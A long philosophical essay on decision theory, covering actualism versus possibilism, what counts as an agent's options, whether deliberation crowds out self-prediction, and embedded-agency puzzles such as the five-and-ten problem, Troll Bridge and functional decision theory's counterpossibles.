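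At least one of these commitments has to be given up. Someone who accepts Lewis's counterfactuals can keep the advice to stay and say that the laws do depend, in the relevant sense, on what Nora does. Evidential theorists reject the advice to stay, as does anyone who uses Dorr's counterfactuals. Kment's rule also conflicts with that advice when Nora is certain that the past and the laws settle what she does. A theory that uses impossible worlds can keep both pieces of advice, but it then falls outside the suppositional family, and the same seems true of a theory that uses Gallow's semantics. On these views, Nora would have run, D would have been true and H would have been false, a combination that no ordinary probability function allows. One could also question whether she should have the same credences in both problems, since the payoffs affect what she expects herself to do.

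Joyce has argued that an agent doesn't really face a choice if the past and the laws leave her only one option, so she should evaluate her options on the assumption that they leave her more than one. Kment tests this idea with the case of Nora, who thinks determinism is very probably true and can bet on it or against it. If she bets on it, she wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. If she bets against it, she loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, as Kment extends it, she should consider only the case in which determinism is false. She would then bet against determinism, risking $1,000,000 to win $1 on a bet she thinks she will very probably lose.

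Elga also considers letting the supposition vary with the problem. Nora could hold the laws fixed when she bets on the laws, and the past fixed when she faces a Newcomb problem about the past, much as speakers hold different facts fixed in different conversations. But somebody could offer her a single bet whose payoff depends on both D and H. The theory would then need a rule for which of them to hold fixed, and Elga sees no obvious general rule.

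## Should she decide by what she could do later or by what she would do?

Nora may also have doubts about herself. Suppose the doors will stay open for another minute, so she would catch the train if she ran all the way up the stairs. She knows from other mornings that she tends to stop on the landing, out of breath, and she expects to do the same today. So even if she started running, she would miss the train. The two conditionals have different antecedents, so both can be true, but the first seems to give her a reason to start running and the second a reason not to.

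Moral philosophers have argued about such choices since the 1970s, mostly using a case that Holly Smith (then publishing as Holly Goldman) devised in 1978 and that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took up in 1986. Professor Procrastinate is asked to review a student's paper before an important job talk. If he accepts and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If he declines, someone else will provide mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. If he accepts and doesn't write it, the student will get no job at all. Procrastinate is able to write the review, but if he accepted, he would not write it. We can assign the three outcomes values of 10, 5 and 0.

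- **Possibilism:** an agent ought to take a step if and only if it belongs to the best course of action that she can carry out over the rest of her life.
- **Actualism:** an agent ought to take a step if and only if she can take it and what would happen if she took it is better than what would happen if she took any alternative.

Possibilists say Procrastinate should accept, because accepting is part of the course worth 10. Actualists say he should decline, because declining would result in 5 and accepting would result in 0. The two sides disagree about which of the things he can do should count when he decides. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains, they can still agree that he is able to accept and, once he has accepted, to write.

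The literature usually assumes a definite fact about whether he would write the review. If there is only a probability p that he would write it after accepting, then accepting has an expected utility of 10p. Declining is still worth 5, so the two choices are equal at p = 0.5. An actualist who uses this calculation will tell a professor who delivers three reviews in ten to decline, and one who delivers seven in ten to accept. For a possibilist, p makes no difference as long as he can still write the review.

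As actualists, Jackson and Pargetter think that Procrastinate ought to decline, because he would not write if he accepted. But they also think that he ought to accept *and* write, because that is the best of the longer courses of action open to him. He can't do both. They reply that he can still do everything he ought to do, by accepting and writing. If he did that, it would be false that he would not write if he accepted, and so false that he ought to decline.

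The blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) objects that this reply doesn't work for probabilities. Suppose p is 0.1, so accepting is worth 1. Even if he accepts and then writes the review, it was very unlikely that he would, and he still ought to have declined. The post concludes that he simply ought to decline, since people can act on reasons for their next act but not on reasons for a whole sequence of acts. That seems too strong, because people do adopt plans, and adopting one can change what they do later.

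### Excuses and first steps

Actualism seems too lenient towards Procrastinate. A reliable colleague with the same skills and free week would have a duty to accept, but Procrastinate escapes this duty just because he is unreliable. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill nobody tomorrow if he kills one person today, but will kill ten tomorrow if he kills nobody today. He is able to refrain from killing on both days. Actualism implies that his own vices give him a duty to kill one person today.

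An actualist can reply that the murderer is still to blame for being someone who would kill ten people tomorrow. That may be true, but most people will also think that he ought not to kill anyone today.

Possibilism has the opposite problem, because it can recommend the first step toward the worst outcome. If Procrastinate accepts because he ought to, and then behaves as usual, the student gets no job. In a harsher version, a student who gets no offer commits suicide. Possibilists still say that Procrastinate ought to accept, however bad the result would be.

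They usually answer that he has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, and a conditional obligation to decline, given that he won't write. They can treat a friend's advice similarly. Fred Feldman grants that a friend who knows Procrastinate should tell him to decline, but holds that this advice, though useful, is false. He compares it with advice to a child who always does the opposite of what people tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on the child's turning right, we should not tell him to turn right.

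This reply keeps the theory consistent, but the unconditional obligation then gives Procrastinate little help. When he is deciding whether to accept, he wants to know what to do given how he will behave next week, and the conditional obligation gives the actualist's answer.

Christopher Woodard (2009) made the same objection with a case closer to Nora's, in which only the agent's own interests are at stake. It would be best for a nervous traveller to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but if she bought the ticket, she would not board, so buying it seems foolish. Woodard argues that if her later behaviour matters here, it should matter in moral cases too. Michael Zimmerman replies that possibilists can treat both cases alike, since both depend on what the agent controls. She can board, so she ought to buy the ticket. If her fear were so strong that she could not board, possibilists would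 agree that she shouldn't buy it. The Encyclopedia reports that intuitions about prudential cases are at least mixed, but many travellers who followed Zimmerman's answer would buy tickets they didn't use.

Possibilism can also excuse vices. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson (2019) imagine Andy, who can spend tonight either playing video games or reading Peter Singer, the philosopher known for his arguments about giving to charity. Playing and then donating tomorrow would be as good as reading and then donating, but Andy will donate only if he reads. Possibilism permits him to play because he *could* still donate afterwards, whereas actualism requires him to read.

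### What the agent can secure now

Procrastinate might not write if he accepted, for either of two reasons. He may be going to accept with no intention of writing, although he would write if he firmly resolved now to do so. Or it may be that no resolution he could make today would get him to write next week. Securitists think that he should accept in the first case and decline in the second, because a later act counts towards what he ought to do now only if he can secure it now, roughly by forming an intention that would lead him to perform it.

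| | A resolution now would get him to write | No resolution now would get him to write |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | Accept | Accept |
| Actualism, as defined above | Decline | Decline |
| Securitism | Accept | Decline |

Smith's 1978 article supports this approach with the example of Jones, who is driving behind a slow truck in a tunnel. She is about to change lanes illegally, and she is not going to accelerate. It seems that she should accelerate, since she is going to change lanes and accelerating would disrupt the traffic less. It also seems that she should stay in her lane, since she is not going to accelerate. But if she did both, she would hit the truck. Smith concludes that Jones should compare complete combinations of actions, rather than hold one part of her present behaviour fixed while she evaluates another. The best combination is to stay in her lane without accelerating.

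Securitists add conditions on how an agent may secure something. *What Are Our Options?* defends the view that an agent's options are what is "scrupulously securable" by her, a notion Douglas Portmore set out in 2011. Something is scrupulously securable only if the attitudes she would need to secure it are ones she could permissibly have. For example, suppose that at two o'clock Doug can ensure that he eats a healthy dinner at six only by believing, irrationally, that his life depends on it. He has no obligation to believe this, so at two o'clock he has no obligation to eat a healthy dinner at six.

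Securitism limits the objection about vices but does not remove it, because a professor whose resolutions never work still escapes the duty to help. Jacob Ross (2012) raised another difficulty with a case like Sally's. Sally is a good person whom kidnappers are going to corrupt. The best resolution she can make today would lead her to kill one person in five years instead of two, though when the day comes she will still be able to kill nobody. On Portmore's view, as of today she ought to kill one person in five years, but on the day itself she ought to kill nobody. Ross's own theory avoids this reversal by requiring her, at every future time, to do the best she can at that time, holding fixed only what is not up to her then.

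Timmerman and Yishai Cohen prefer to separate two senses of "ought", a position they call hybridism. The moral "ought" follows possibilism. The practical "ought" depends partly on the agent's failings, and in that sense she may be required to do something wrong now to stop herself doing something worse later. This seems to describe the murderer well. He has a duty to kill nobody, and he can't cancel it by planning to kill ten people. But if he wants to know which choice today will lead to fewer deaths, he has to consider what he would do tomorrow.

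### Acts, decisions and tryings

If Nora's options depend on what she can secure by forming an intention, running to the doors may not be one of them. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, distinguishes three kinds of action that could serve as options. An outer act, such as reaching the doors, involves interacting with the world. An agent makes a decision when she forms a mental state directed at an outer act, and she tries when that state guides her towards completing the act. Suppose somebody has strapped down Benny's arm without his noticing, and then tells him to raise it. His nerves fire and his muscles contract, but his arm stays where it is. He has decided and tried to raise it, but has not performed the outer act.

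Treating outer acts as options causes a problem when the agent isn't sure she can perform them. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) gives the example of raising his arms. He is almost sure that he can, but there is a tiny chance that he is paralysed. If "I raise my arms" is an option, its expected utility leaves out the bad outcome of being paralysed, because nobody who raises his arms is paralysed. The act then looks attractive only because it implies that he isn't paralysed, which is no reason to raise his arms.

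Brian Hedden's example of Jane, which Schwarz quotes in an earlier blog post, shows how this can lead to dangerous advice. Jane is hiking and comes to a fast creek that is mid-thigh deep. She is able to cross it, and crossing has the highest expected utility of the things she can do. But she seriously doubts she would get across, and Hedden thinks she ought not to cross. The calculation that favours crossing assumes that she crosses, so it ignores the chance that the water will sweep her away.

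Hedden (2012), in *Options and the subjective ought*, concludes that an agent's options are the decisions she is able to make. When Jane evaluates *deciding* to cross, she has to consider the possibility that she decides to cross and fails. Mullen defends a similar view, on which a person's options are typically the decisions she is certain she can make. He wants a theory on which agents really have their options and can recognise them as theirs, and he thinks the best way to achieve this is to determine the options from the agent's perspective.

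Schwarz agrees that options are something like decisions, but thinks ordinary descriptions of decisions are too coarse and don't provide certainty. A skilled marksman controls thousands of slightly different ways of holding his rifle, and "he decides to shoot at the target" fits all of them. People can also be unsure what they have decided or whether they were able to decide it. For example, a demon could be watching someone's brain, ready to strike her down if she is about to decide to turn left.

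His own proposal borrows from the design of robots. Suppose a robot can send its motors a command that usually moves it to the left, and it expects the command to work with probability 0.8. Schwarz gives the command a label that says nothing about the world. He treats this label as the robot's option, rather than moving left, because the floor may be slippery. The robot learns from experience what tends to happen when it chooses the label. If it discovers that the floor is slippery, it may lower the probability of moving left to 0.5, but the option stays the same. Schwarz thinks we should model human choices the same way, with a label for each internal state that can control what a person does.

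Mullen's account and Schwarz's have much the same consequence for Nora. She should evaluate what she can settle on now, and include the chance that her legs or her resolve will fail. Schwarz says that ordinary descriptions are usually good enough for practical purposes. The accounts differ more over people who doubt that they can even make a certain decision. Schwarz is inclined to set aside cases where the agent lacks full control over her decisions, and worries that he may also have to set aside cases where she only suspects that she lacks it. Mullen tries to cover such doubts by treating some options as counterfactuals instead of actions. This complicates his theory, but anyone who has doubted her own willpower will want a theory that addresses those doubts.

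A decision is more suitable as an option for Nora than trying to reach the doors, because trying takes time and she may stop halfway. While she stands on the stairs, she can settle only how to begin and what to resolve.

### Giving up halfway

As before, let catching the train after a run be worth 8 to Nora, missing it after a run −2, and missing it without a run 0. Assume that starting to run and stopping on the landing is also worth −2. If she lists "run all the way" among her options, she will value it at 8 and start running, however often she has given up in the past. The creek example illustrates this mistake. Suppose she instead considers the probability p that she keeps going once she starts. Starting is then worth 8p − 2(1 − p) = 10p − 2, which is better than staying whenever p is above 0.2. Procrastinate needed a probability above 0.5 because accepting the review meant giving up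 a certain 5, whereas Nora risks only a wasted effort.

The value of p may depend on how she decides. Suppose her experience of these stairs supports the following estimates:

| Nora's decision | Chance that she keeps going | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Start running and see how it goes | 0.1 | −1 |
| Run without stopping until she reaches the doors | 0.6 | 4 |
| Stay | – | 0 |

She should resolve to run without stopping. But suppose she thinks that if she started, there is a 90 per cent chance she would run half-heartedly. If she treats "start running" as a single option, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15, and its value is −0.5. She will then stay on the stairs, although she could make a decision worth 4. Like Jones in the tunnel, she would be treating part of her present choice as already fixed.

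Jackson and Pargetter would say that the two calculations answer different questions. They decide whether Nora ought to start running by comparing that with what she would do instead, but they decide what she ought to do by comparing all the most specific acts available to her. The blog post *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) argues that any remaining disagreement about which comparison to use is only about the meaning of "ought". That may be right, but Nora needs the second comparison, because the first leaves out the difference between a half-hearted start and a determined one.

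Now suppose a firm resolution would help no more than a half-hearted one, so her chance of keeping going is 0.1 whatever she decides. Every way of starting is then worth −1, and she should stay. Possibilists would still tell her to start, because she can run all the way and that would be best. If she did, she would probably stop on the landing and miss the train.

But the prediction that justifies staying would not justify stopping if she did start. On the landing, she would still have good reason to continue, because going on would get her the train and stopping would not. If she stopped out of weakness, she could not excuse it by saying she had expected to stop. A cramp would be different because it would make her unable to go on. Possibilists too would agree that she should not have started if a cramp was bound to stop her.

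She may also have overlooked some options. If a friend is standing next to her and she never gives up in a race, she can challenge him to race her to the doors. That might raise her chance of keeping going to 0.9, which would make deciding to run worth 7.

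## What can an agent infer about actions it knows it will not take?

Suppose Nora has stood still on these stairs so often that she is certain she will do so again. She can still wonder whether running would get her the train, but the usual definition of conditional probability, the ratio formula, gives her no answer:

**Cr(C | R) = Cr(C and R) / Cr(R)**

Evidential decision theory ranks running by Cr(C | R), which is Cr(C and R) divided by Cr(R). Since she is certain that she won't run, both are 0 and the ratio is undefined. The theory therefore can't compare running with staying, even though the doors are open and ten seconds away.

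Alan Hájek argued in 2003 that the formula is at fault, because a conditional probability can be well defined even when its condition has probability zero. The probability that Nora runs, given that she runs, is surely 1, however unlikely she is to run. If we treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio, she can be certain that she won't run and still be 90 per cent confident of catching the train given that she runs. Causal decision theory doesn't need this change, because it uses her credence in the if-sentence, Cr(R > C), and never divides by Cr(R).

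### Choosing without predicting

Other philosophers think that Nora shouldn't have a credence in R at all while she is making up her mind. Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it absurd to have subjective probabilities for things under one's own control. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends a weak and a strong version of this idea:

- **Weak thesis:** while Nora is choosing, she must regard each of her options as a serious possibility.
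- **Strong thesis:** while she is choosing, she should not assign a probability to her taking any particular option.

On the weak thesis, if Nora is absolutely certain that she will stay, she has nothing left to decide. But she need not be absolutely certain of staying to give leaving a probability of zero. If somebody tosses a fair coin forever, the probability is 1 that the proportion of heads approaches one half, but we don't rule out every sequence in which it doesn't.

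Levi's argument for the strong thesis uses the common idea that a person's credence in something is the rate at which she would bet on it.

1. Nora prefers running to staying, and she can do either.
2. Somebody offers her a bet that pays $10 if she runs and nothing if she stays.
3. At any price below $10, she does better by buying the bet and running than by running without it. So she should be willing to pay anything up to $10.
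4. If her credence equals her betting rate, she is certain that she will run.
5. By the weak thesis, running is then her only option.
6. So a rule for choosing the best option has nothing to choose between.

Levi concludes that she should do without such credences. He claims only that they are useless for deciding what to do, not that having them is incoherent.

Rabinowicz (2002), *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, rejects step 4. The bet gives Nora a new reason to run, so the price she would pay for it doesn't show what probability she gave to running before the offer. He concludes that probabilities and betting rates are less closely connected than they seem. He also objects that if she has any doubt about whether she would run after buying the bet, she may be wary of paying nearly $10 for it. Levi replies that in that case running isn't under her control, and so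 isn't one of the options he is discussing. This answers the objection about doubt but not Rabinowicz's main point, since Nora could have a credence that no bet would measure.

Hájek points out in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that the thesis also has odd consequences. Suppose he is deliberating between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and is certain that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he may not have a credence about where he will go, he may not have one about whether his wife will worry either. Or suppose you know enough about somebody's situation and habits to be fairly confident of what she will choose, and you then discover that she is you. It would be strange if you then had to give up that credence.

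People can also compare how likely they are to choose each option while they deliberate. A diner choosing a drink can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than a shot of petrol. Hájek thinks that people who are uncertain about their own choices have good reason to assign probabilities to them, because probability is our best theory of uncertainty.

In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Katia Vavova replies that he misses the most plausible version of the view he attacks, which concerns whether a deliberating agent can rationally accommodate *evidence* about what she is likely to do. James Joyce rejects Levi's thesis but accepts something close to this version. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce says that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions. Nora's record of standing still is good evidence for a bystander, but by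 deciding to run she can create better evidence that she will run.

In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) find that much of the dispute between Joyce and Levi is terminological, because Joyce counts some parts of an intention as beliefs and Levi doesn't. They trace the idea the two share to Frank Ramsey, who noted that when it is up to us whether p is true, we can have a degree of belief in q given p without having a definite degree of belief in p. So Nora can judge how likely she is to catch the train if she runs without first estimating how likely she is to run.

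Ramsey made an exception for future actions, about which a person can sensibly ask, "Shall I be able to keep it up?" The exception fits Nora's worry about stopping on the landing. While she is on the stairs, she can't settle what she will do on the landing just by deciding, so her record is relevant to that, though much less relevant to whether she takes the first step.

### Five dollars or ten

A program that reasons about its own code can't always set aside a prediction in this way. A program's output for a given input is a matter of logic, and standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that an ideal reasoner that knew its own code would therefore know its action before comparing its options. Their example is the five-and-ten problem, in which a program whose only goal is money can take either a $5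 bill or a $10 bill.

The program, A, knows its own code and the rules of its small world. If it takes the $10, it gets $10, and if it takes the $5, it gets $5. It decides as follows:

- It searches for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form "If A takes the $5, it gets x, and if A takes the $10, it gets y", where x and y can be $0, $5 or $10.
- If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5.
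- Otherwise it takes the $10.

This looks safe, because $10 is more than $5. But the "if" in these sentences is the material conditional, which allows vacuous truth. Let P be the following sentence:

**P: If A takes the $5, it gets $5, and if A takes the $10, it gets $0.**

If A takes the $5, the second half of P is vacuously true, just as "if Nora ran, the station caught fire" is true when she does not run. We still have to explain how A could prove P before it has chosen.

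The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if a standard theory of arithmetic proves □P → P, where □P means "P is provable in the theory", then the theory proves P. A consistent theory therefore can't prove □P → P for every sentence P, but only for the sentences it proves anyway. When P is a contradiction, □P → P amounts to the claim that the theory is consistent, so Löb's theorem implies Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

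Here is how the theorem applies to A:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Given enough time, A's search finds a proof of P. In P, x is $5 and y is $0, so x is greater than y.
3. By its code, A therefore takes the $5.
4. By the rules of its world, it gets $5. So the first half of P is true.
5. Since A takes the $5, it doesn't take the $10. So the second half of P is vacuously true.
6. Both halves are true, so P is true. Steps 1 to 5 have shown that if P is provable, then P is true.
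7. Those steps used only A's code, the rules of its world and elementary logic, so the theory can carry them out. It therefore proves □P → P.
8. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves P.
9. So A's search finds a proof of P, and A takes the $5.

A has not made a logical error. P is true because A takes the $5. "If A takes the $10, it gets $10" is also true and provable, and the two don't conflict because A doesn't take the $10. Only P affects what A does, because A's code responds to proofs in which the $5 is the better choice. More time to think doesn't help A, because a longer search would find the proof of P.

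Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. In a human version, Nora would stay because she is convinced that she would miss the train if she ran, and her only reason for believing this would be that she will stay. People rarely make this mistake. Someone who is sure she will take the $10 may think, "I'd have to be blind to take the $5", but she can still see that $5 is less.

The same problem can arise even if A doesn't take the $10 only by default. Suppose A instead looks for any proof about what both actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and then takes the better action according to that proof. In the simple version of the problem, A takes the $10 because the correct proof is very short. But if we replace the rules with an equivalent but much more complicated computation, the correct proof grows longer while the spurious one hardly does, so A may find the spurious one first.

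### A proof that brings about what it proves

A's search has a time limit, so strictly speaking the derivation needs a version of Löb's theorem about proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, a 2026 paper, gives one that follows work by Andrew Critch. Roughly, suppose that, for every large enough k, the theory proves that a sentence about k is true if it has a proof of length at most k. Then the sentence has such a proof for every k beyond some point. Critch's derivation assumed that the theory can check any proof with a second proof of proportional length. The 2026 paper replaces this assumption with a weaker result, which allows the length of the second proof to grow as a power of the length of the first.

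The paper applies the theorem to a program that cooperates with another program only if it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. When the program plays against a copy of itself, the argument follows the same pattern as steps 1 to 9. If there is a proof that both cooperate, both searches find it, and both programs cooperate. The bounded theorem implies that such a proof exists, so they cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a similar result as a way for programs that read each other's code to cooperate where classical game theory predicts defection. It also reports that researchers have checked results of this kind in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify.

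In both problems, finding the proof makes the program act so that the proved sentence is true. Because the sentences differ, the result is good when two programs both end up cooperating, but poor when a program ends up with $5. A general ban on self-fulfilling proofs would therefore prevent both useful and harmful reasoning.

### Taking the action one has ruled out

A more selective remedy is to add a rule to the program. Before A compares its options, it looks for a proof that it will not take a particular action. If it finds one, it takes that action at once.

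The rule blocks the spurious proof, though it sounds perverse. Suppose there were a proof of P. The rules of A's world imply that if A takes the $10, it gets $10, while P implies that it gets $0. It can't get both, so a slightly longer proof would show that A doesn't take the $10. If the first search is long enough to find that proof, the rule would make A take the $10, and the theory would have proved something false. So if the theory proves only truths, no proof of P is short enough to mislead A, and no proof ever triggers the rule.

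Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe a program that gets the same protection from the order of its search. It first looks for an action that provably leads to the best possible outcome. If it finds none, it tries the next best outcome, and so on. Suppose the theory proves that the program won't take a certain action. Then it also proves, vacuously, that this action leads to the best outcome. The program must therefore take either this action, which would make the theory wrong, or another that provably leads to the best outcome. So either the program gets the best outcome, or there is no action that it provably won't take.

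This protects a program only when it evaluates its own choice. Suppose we ask it to find the best action for a different program, which can take High, Medium or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, but whose code always outputs Low. The theory proves that the other program doesn't take Medium, and therefore that taking Medium would yield 3. If the search tries Medium before High, it recommends Medium. Soares and Fallenstein also point out that the method needs a proof of what an action leads to, and often there is none when chance is involved.

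In a puzzle known as Troll Bridge, the rule can even produce a new spurious proof. Let Nora be a program that follows the rule and otherwise takes the option with the best provable result. As before, catching the train is worth 8, running and missing it −2, and staying 0. The guard will lock the doors if she runs and her theory of arithmetic is inconsistent. Otherwise, he will leave them open.

1. Suppose the theory proves that if Nora runs, she misses the train.
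2. Suppose also that she runs. Staying is provably worth 0, which is better than −2. So she must be running either because the theory proves that she won't run, or because it also proves that running gets her the train.
3. In the latter case, the theory proves that running leads both to catching the train and to missing it. So it again proves that she won't run.
4. But she does run, and the theory can prove this by following her code step by step. So the theory is inconsistent.
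5. The guard therefore locks the doors, and she misses the train.
6. So if it is provable that she misses the train if she runs, then it is true. The theory can prove this by steps 1 to 5, so by Löb's theorem it proves that she misses the train if she runs.
7. She stays.

If the theory is consistent, as we believe, the guard would have left the doors open. Nora stays because she can prove that running would mean there was something wrong with her reasoning. The rule was supposed to keep the option of running available for comparison, and it does, but she still evaluates that option badly.

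### Adding some uncertainty

Real machines can fail, so perhaps a program should never be certain of its own action. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider a program that is almost certain to take the worse of two actions and would take the better one only if cosmic rays damaged its circuits. It has a positive credence that it will take the better action, so the ratio formula works. But given that it takes that action, it has been damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset, so it may rank the worse action higher. Nora would make the same mistake if she refused to run because only a brain injury could make her run.

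Demski and Garrabrant discuss a better way to add uncertainty, in which the program takes a different action if it becomes too sure of what it will do. Unlike the rule about proofs, this method makes the program take each action from time to time, so it can learn from what happens. If Nora ran on one morning in a hundred without being able to predict which, she would eventually find out how often she catches the train when she runs.

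What she learns this way may still not apply to her ordinary choices. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a candidate for a security guard job meets an interviewer who can read her source code. Stealing once as an unpredictable experiment might benefit her, because the interviewer can't foresee it or might not punish a single anomaly, but a policy of stealing would keep her from getting the job. Her experiments could therefore make stealing look better than it is.

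### Asking what the procedure would output

The interviewer responds to how the candidate decides as well as to what she does. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, takes this into account by changing the supposition. An agent should ask what would happen if her decision procedure gave a certain output, rather than what would happen if she performed a certain act. If f is the procedure, the formula is:

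**FU(A) = Σ Cr(O, supposing that f outputs A) · V(O)**

Causal and functional decision theory disagree about a game between two identical programs. Each program either cooperates or defects, and neither can affect the other. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other program cooperates. Causal decision theory holds p fixed, so cooperating is worth 2p, defecting is worth 2p + 1, and the program should defect. Functional decision theory instead compares the possible outputs of f, which both programs run. If f output "cooperate", each program would get 2, and if it output "defect", each would get 1, so the theory recommends cooperating. It recommends taking one box from the oracle for the same reason, because the oracle's prediction depends on the procedure.

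Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, thinks this is the wrong question. In his blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he imagines that you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. According to functional decision theory, you should refuse, because someone whose decision procedure leads them to refuse would probably not have been blackmailed. Schwarz answers that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer one of your options. He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

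He also describes a man who is certain that having children would make him miserable, but who has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing. So the theory implies that he should have children and be miserable. The case is far-fetched, but it shows that applying the theory means supposing a different output wherever anyone has used the procedure, including in the past.

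It is also unclear whether the supposition makes sense. If f is a particular mathematical function, its output for a given input is as necessary as 7 + 5 = 12. So if f outputs "stay", the conditional "If f had output 'run', Nora would have caught the train" is a counterpossible. Lewis's small miracle doesn't help, because a few extra neurons or a stray electrical charge could change what Nora's hardware does but not what f outputs.

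### Are all counterpossibles true?

Williamson defends the orthodox view that all counterfactuals with impossible antecedents are true. He thinks some seem false because people rely on a rule of thumb, which is to reject "if A, then not B" once they accept "if A, then B". The rule is sound when A is possible, as the exclusion proof showed for Nora's two sentences, but people keep using it when A is impossible, where it fails. Mathematics gives the view some support. The proof that there is no largest prime works only if the mathematician accepts, on the supposition that there is one, both that a certain number is prime and that it isn't.

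Schwarz uses the same kind of proof to argue against functional decision theory. If mathematical derivation determines what would have been the case, then anything would have been the case if f had given another output. For example, if f had recommended two boxes, the opaque box would have been empty, but it would also have contained a million dollars and a round square. Because all these conditionals would be true, they couldn't help anyone choose.

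But some counterpossibles seem informative. Soares and Fallenstein give an example from computer science. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve). It seems right that if P were equal to NP, much of the encryption on the internet would fail, and it would still seem right after somebody proved that P ≠ NP. If the orthodox view is correct, "if P were equal to NP, the encryption would be perfectly safe" would then be just as true, although no security expert would assert it.

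The main alternative is to add impossible worlds, which we discussed with bets on the laws. In the closest impossible world where f outputs "run", the rest of arithmetic is mostly unchanged, Nora runs, and the doors are as they actually are. The if-sentence about f can then be true while the opposite one is false. But it is hard to decide what else changes in that world, such as what f outputs in a slightly different situation, or what happens to a program that copies f four times out of five, or to one that gives the same outputs but has different code. Soares and Fallenstein know of no general way to decide this, and they aren't sure that there is one.

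Schwarz adds that the resulting credences may not be probabilities. Say Nora supposes that f outputs "run" but remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that f outputs "stay". If her credences follow logic, she has credence 1 in each output. But f gives only one output, so her credences in the two should add up to 1.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, answers that we must separate the agent's logical words from those of the theorist who describes her. Intuitionist mathematicians use "not" in a way that leaves them uncertain about "A or not A". A theorist can describe their credences with ordinary probabilities, as long as she doesn't confuse their "not" with her own. Similarly, we can treat an impossible supposition as a change in how the agent interprets her words. The agent looks for an interpretation on which "f outputs 'run'"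 is true, then checks whether "Nora catches the train" is also true on that interpretation.

This shows that credences under an impossible supposition can still obey the probability axioms, but it doesn't settle which of the very many interpretations a program should use. Kocurek accepts that context has to select the reasonable ones. He suggests that artificial agents might learn which ways of evaluating counterpossibles work best in typical situations. They would then need a way to recognise success that didn't already rely on the counterpossibles.

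### Who needs the impossible supposition?

Kocurek also argues that most agents never face the problem. "Nora's decision procedure" can refer to the particular function f that she actually uses, which could not have given a different output. Or it can work like "the driver of the 8:05", which refers to whoever happens to be driving that day. In the second sense, "if Nora's procedure had output 'run'" is about possible situations in which she uses some other procedure, and nothing in mathematics rules those out.

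The two readings are equivalent only if she is certain she would have used f whatever it had output. People can rarely be certain of this, because they don't know exactly how they make decisions. Kocurek mentions two possible exceptions: somebody who learns her procedure through years of therapy or invasive brain scans, and a decision theorist who is sure she would follow her theory whatever it recommended. A program with access to its source code is a more realistic exception, and Yudkowsky and Soares had such programs in mind.

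Schwarz similarly suggests that Nora could suppose she is the kind of agent who runs in situations like this. This is an ordinary contingent claim, since such agents could exist, although they might not follow functional decision theory. He sees no reason to insist that, under every supposition, she remain certain that she follows the theory. According to Kocurek, the contingent reading still leads to the verdicts that supporters of functional decision theory want in their standard cases, including taking one box in the oracle case.

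This seems to be enough for Nora on the stairs. She can suppose that she is someone who runs when the doors are open without contradicting anything she knows about arithmetic. A program that has just printed its own code can't do the same if it treats the printout as a fixed fact. That code yields only one action, so supposing that the program takes the other contradicts the printout, however the supposition is worded.

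### Giving up the counterfactual or the code

Such a program could do without counterfactuals about its own action. On this approach, there are only the actions it takes and what it observes, and there is no fact about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Before it has worked out what it will do, more than one action is possible as far as it can tell, and it can choose using material conditionals it can prove, such as "If I run, I catch the train". It takes the action with the best guaranteed result.

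The conditionals are useful only while the program is uncertain what it will do. Once it knows that it stayed, every conditional that begins "If I ran" is vacuously true. An observer with a faster computer may have known from the start that the program would stay, so the two may disagree about whether it chose well, and on this view neither has a privileged standpoint. The approach also brings back the five-and-ten problem. A program that becomes sure of its action too early can prove that the alternative would be terrible, so it still needs something like the rule of taking an action it has ruled out.

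The other solution is to let the code vary. Suppose the program reads its code, S, and then stays. The same code can't produce both staying and running in the same situation, so if the program had run, it would have had different code and read that instead of S. This describes a consistent world. It also blocks the spurious proof, which depends on S outputting "stay" and so doesn't apply if the program's code isn't S.

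The drawback of this supposition is that it changes the past. If the code had been different, the programmers would have had some reason to write it differently. Critics worry that this can lead a program to choose badly. For example, a program might have faced the five-and-ten problem many times and always found $10 on the left and $5 on the right. To evaluate going right, it has to consider a program that goes right despite this experience. The most plausible world containing such a program may be very unlike ours, and perhaps the right-hand path usually pays $100 there. The original program would then go right, expecting $100, and get $5.

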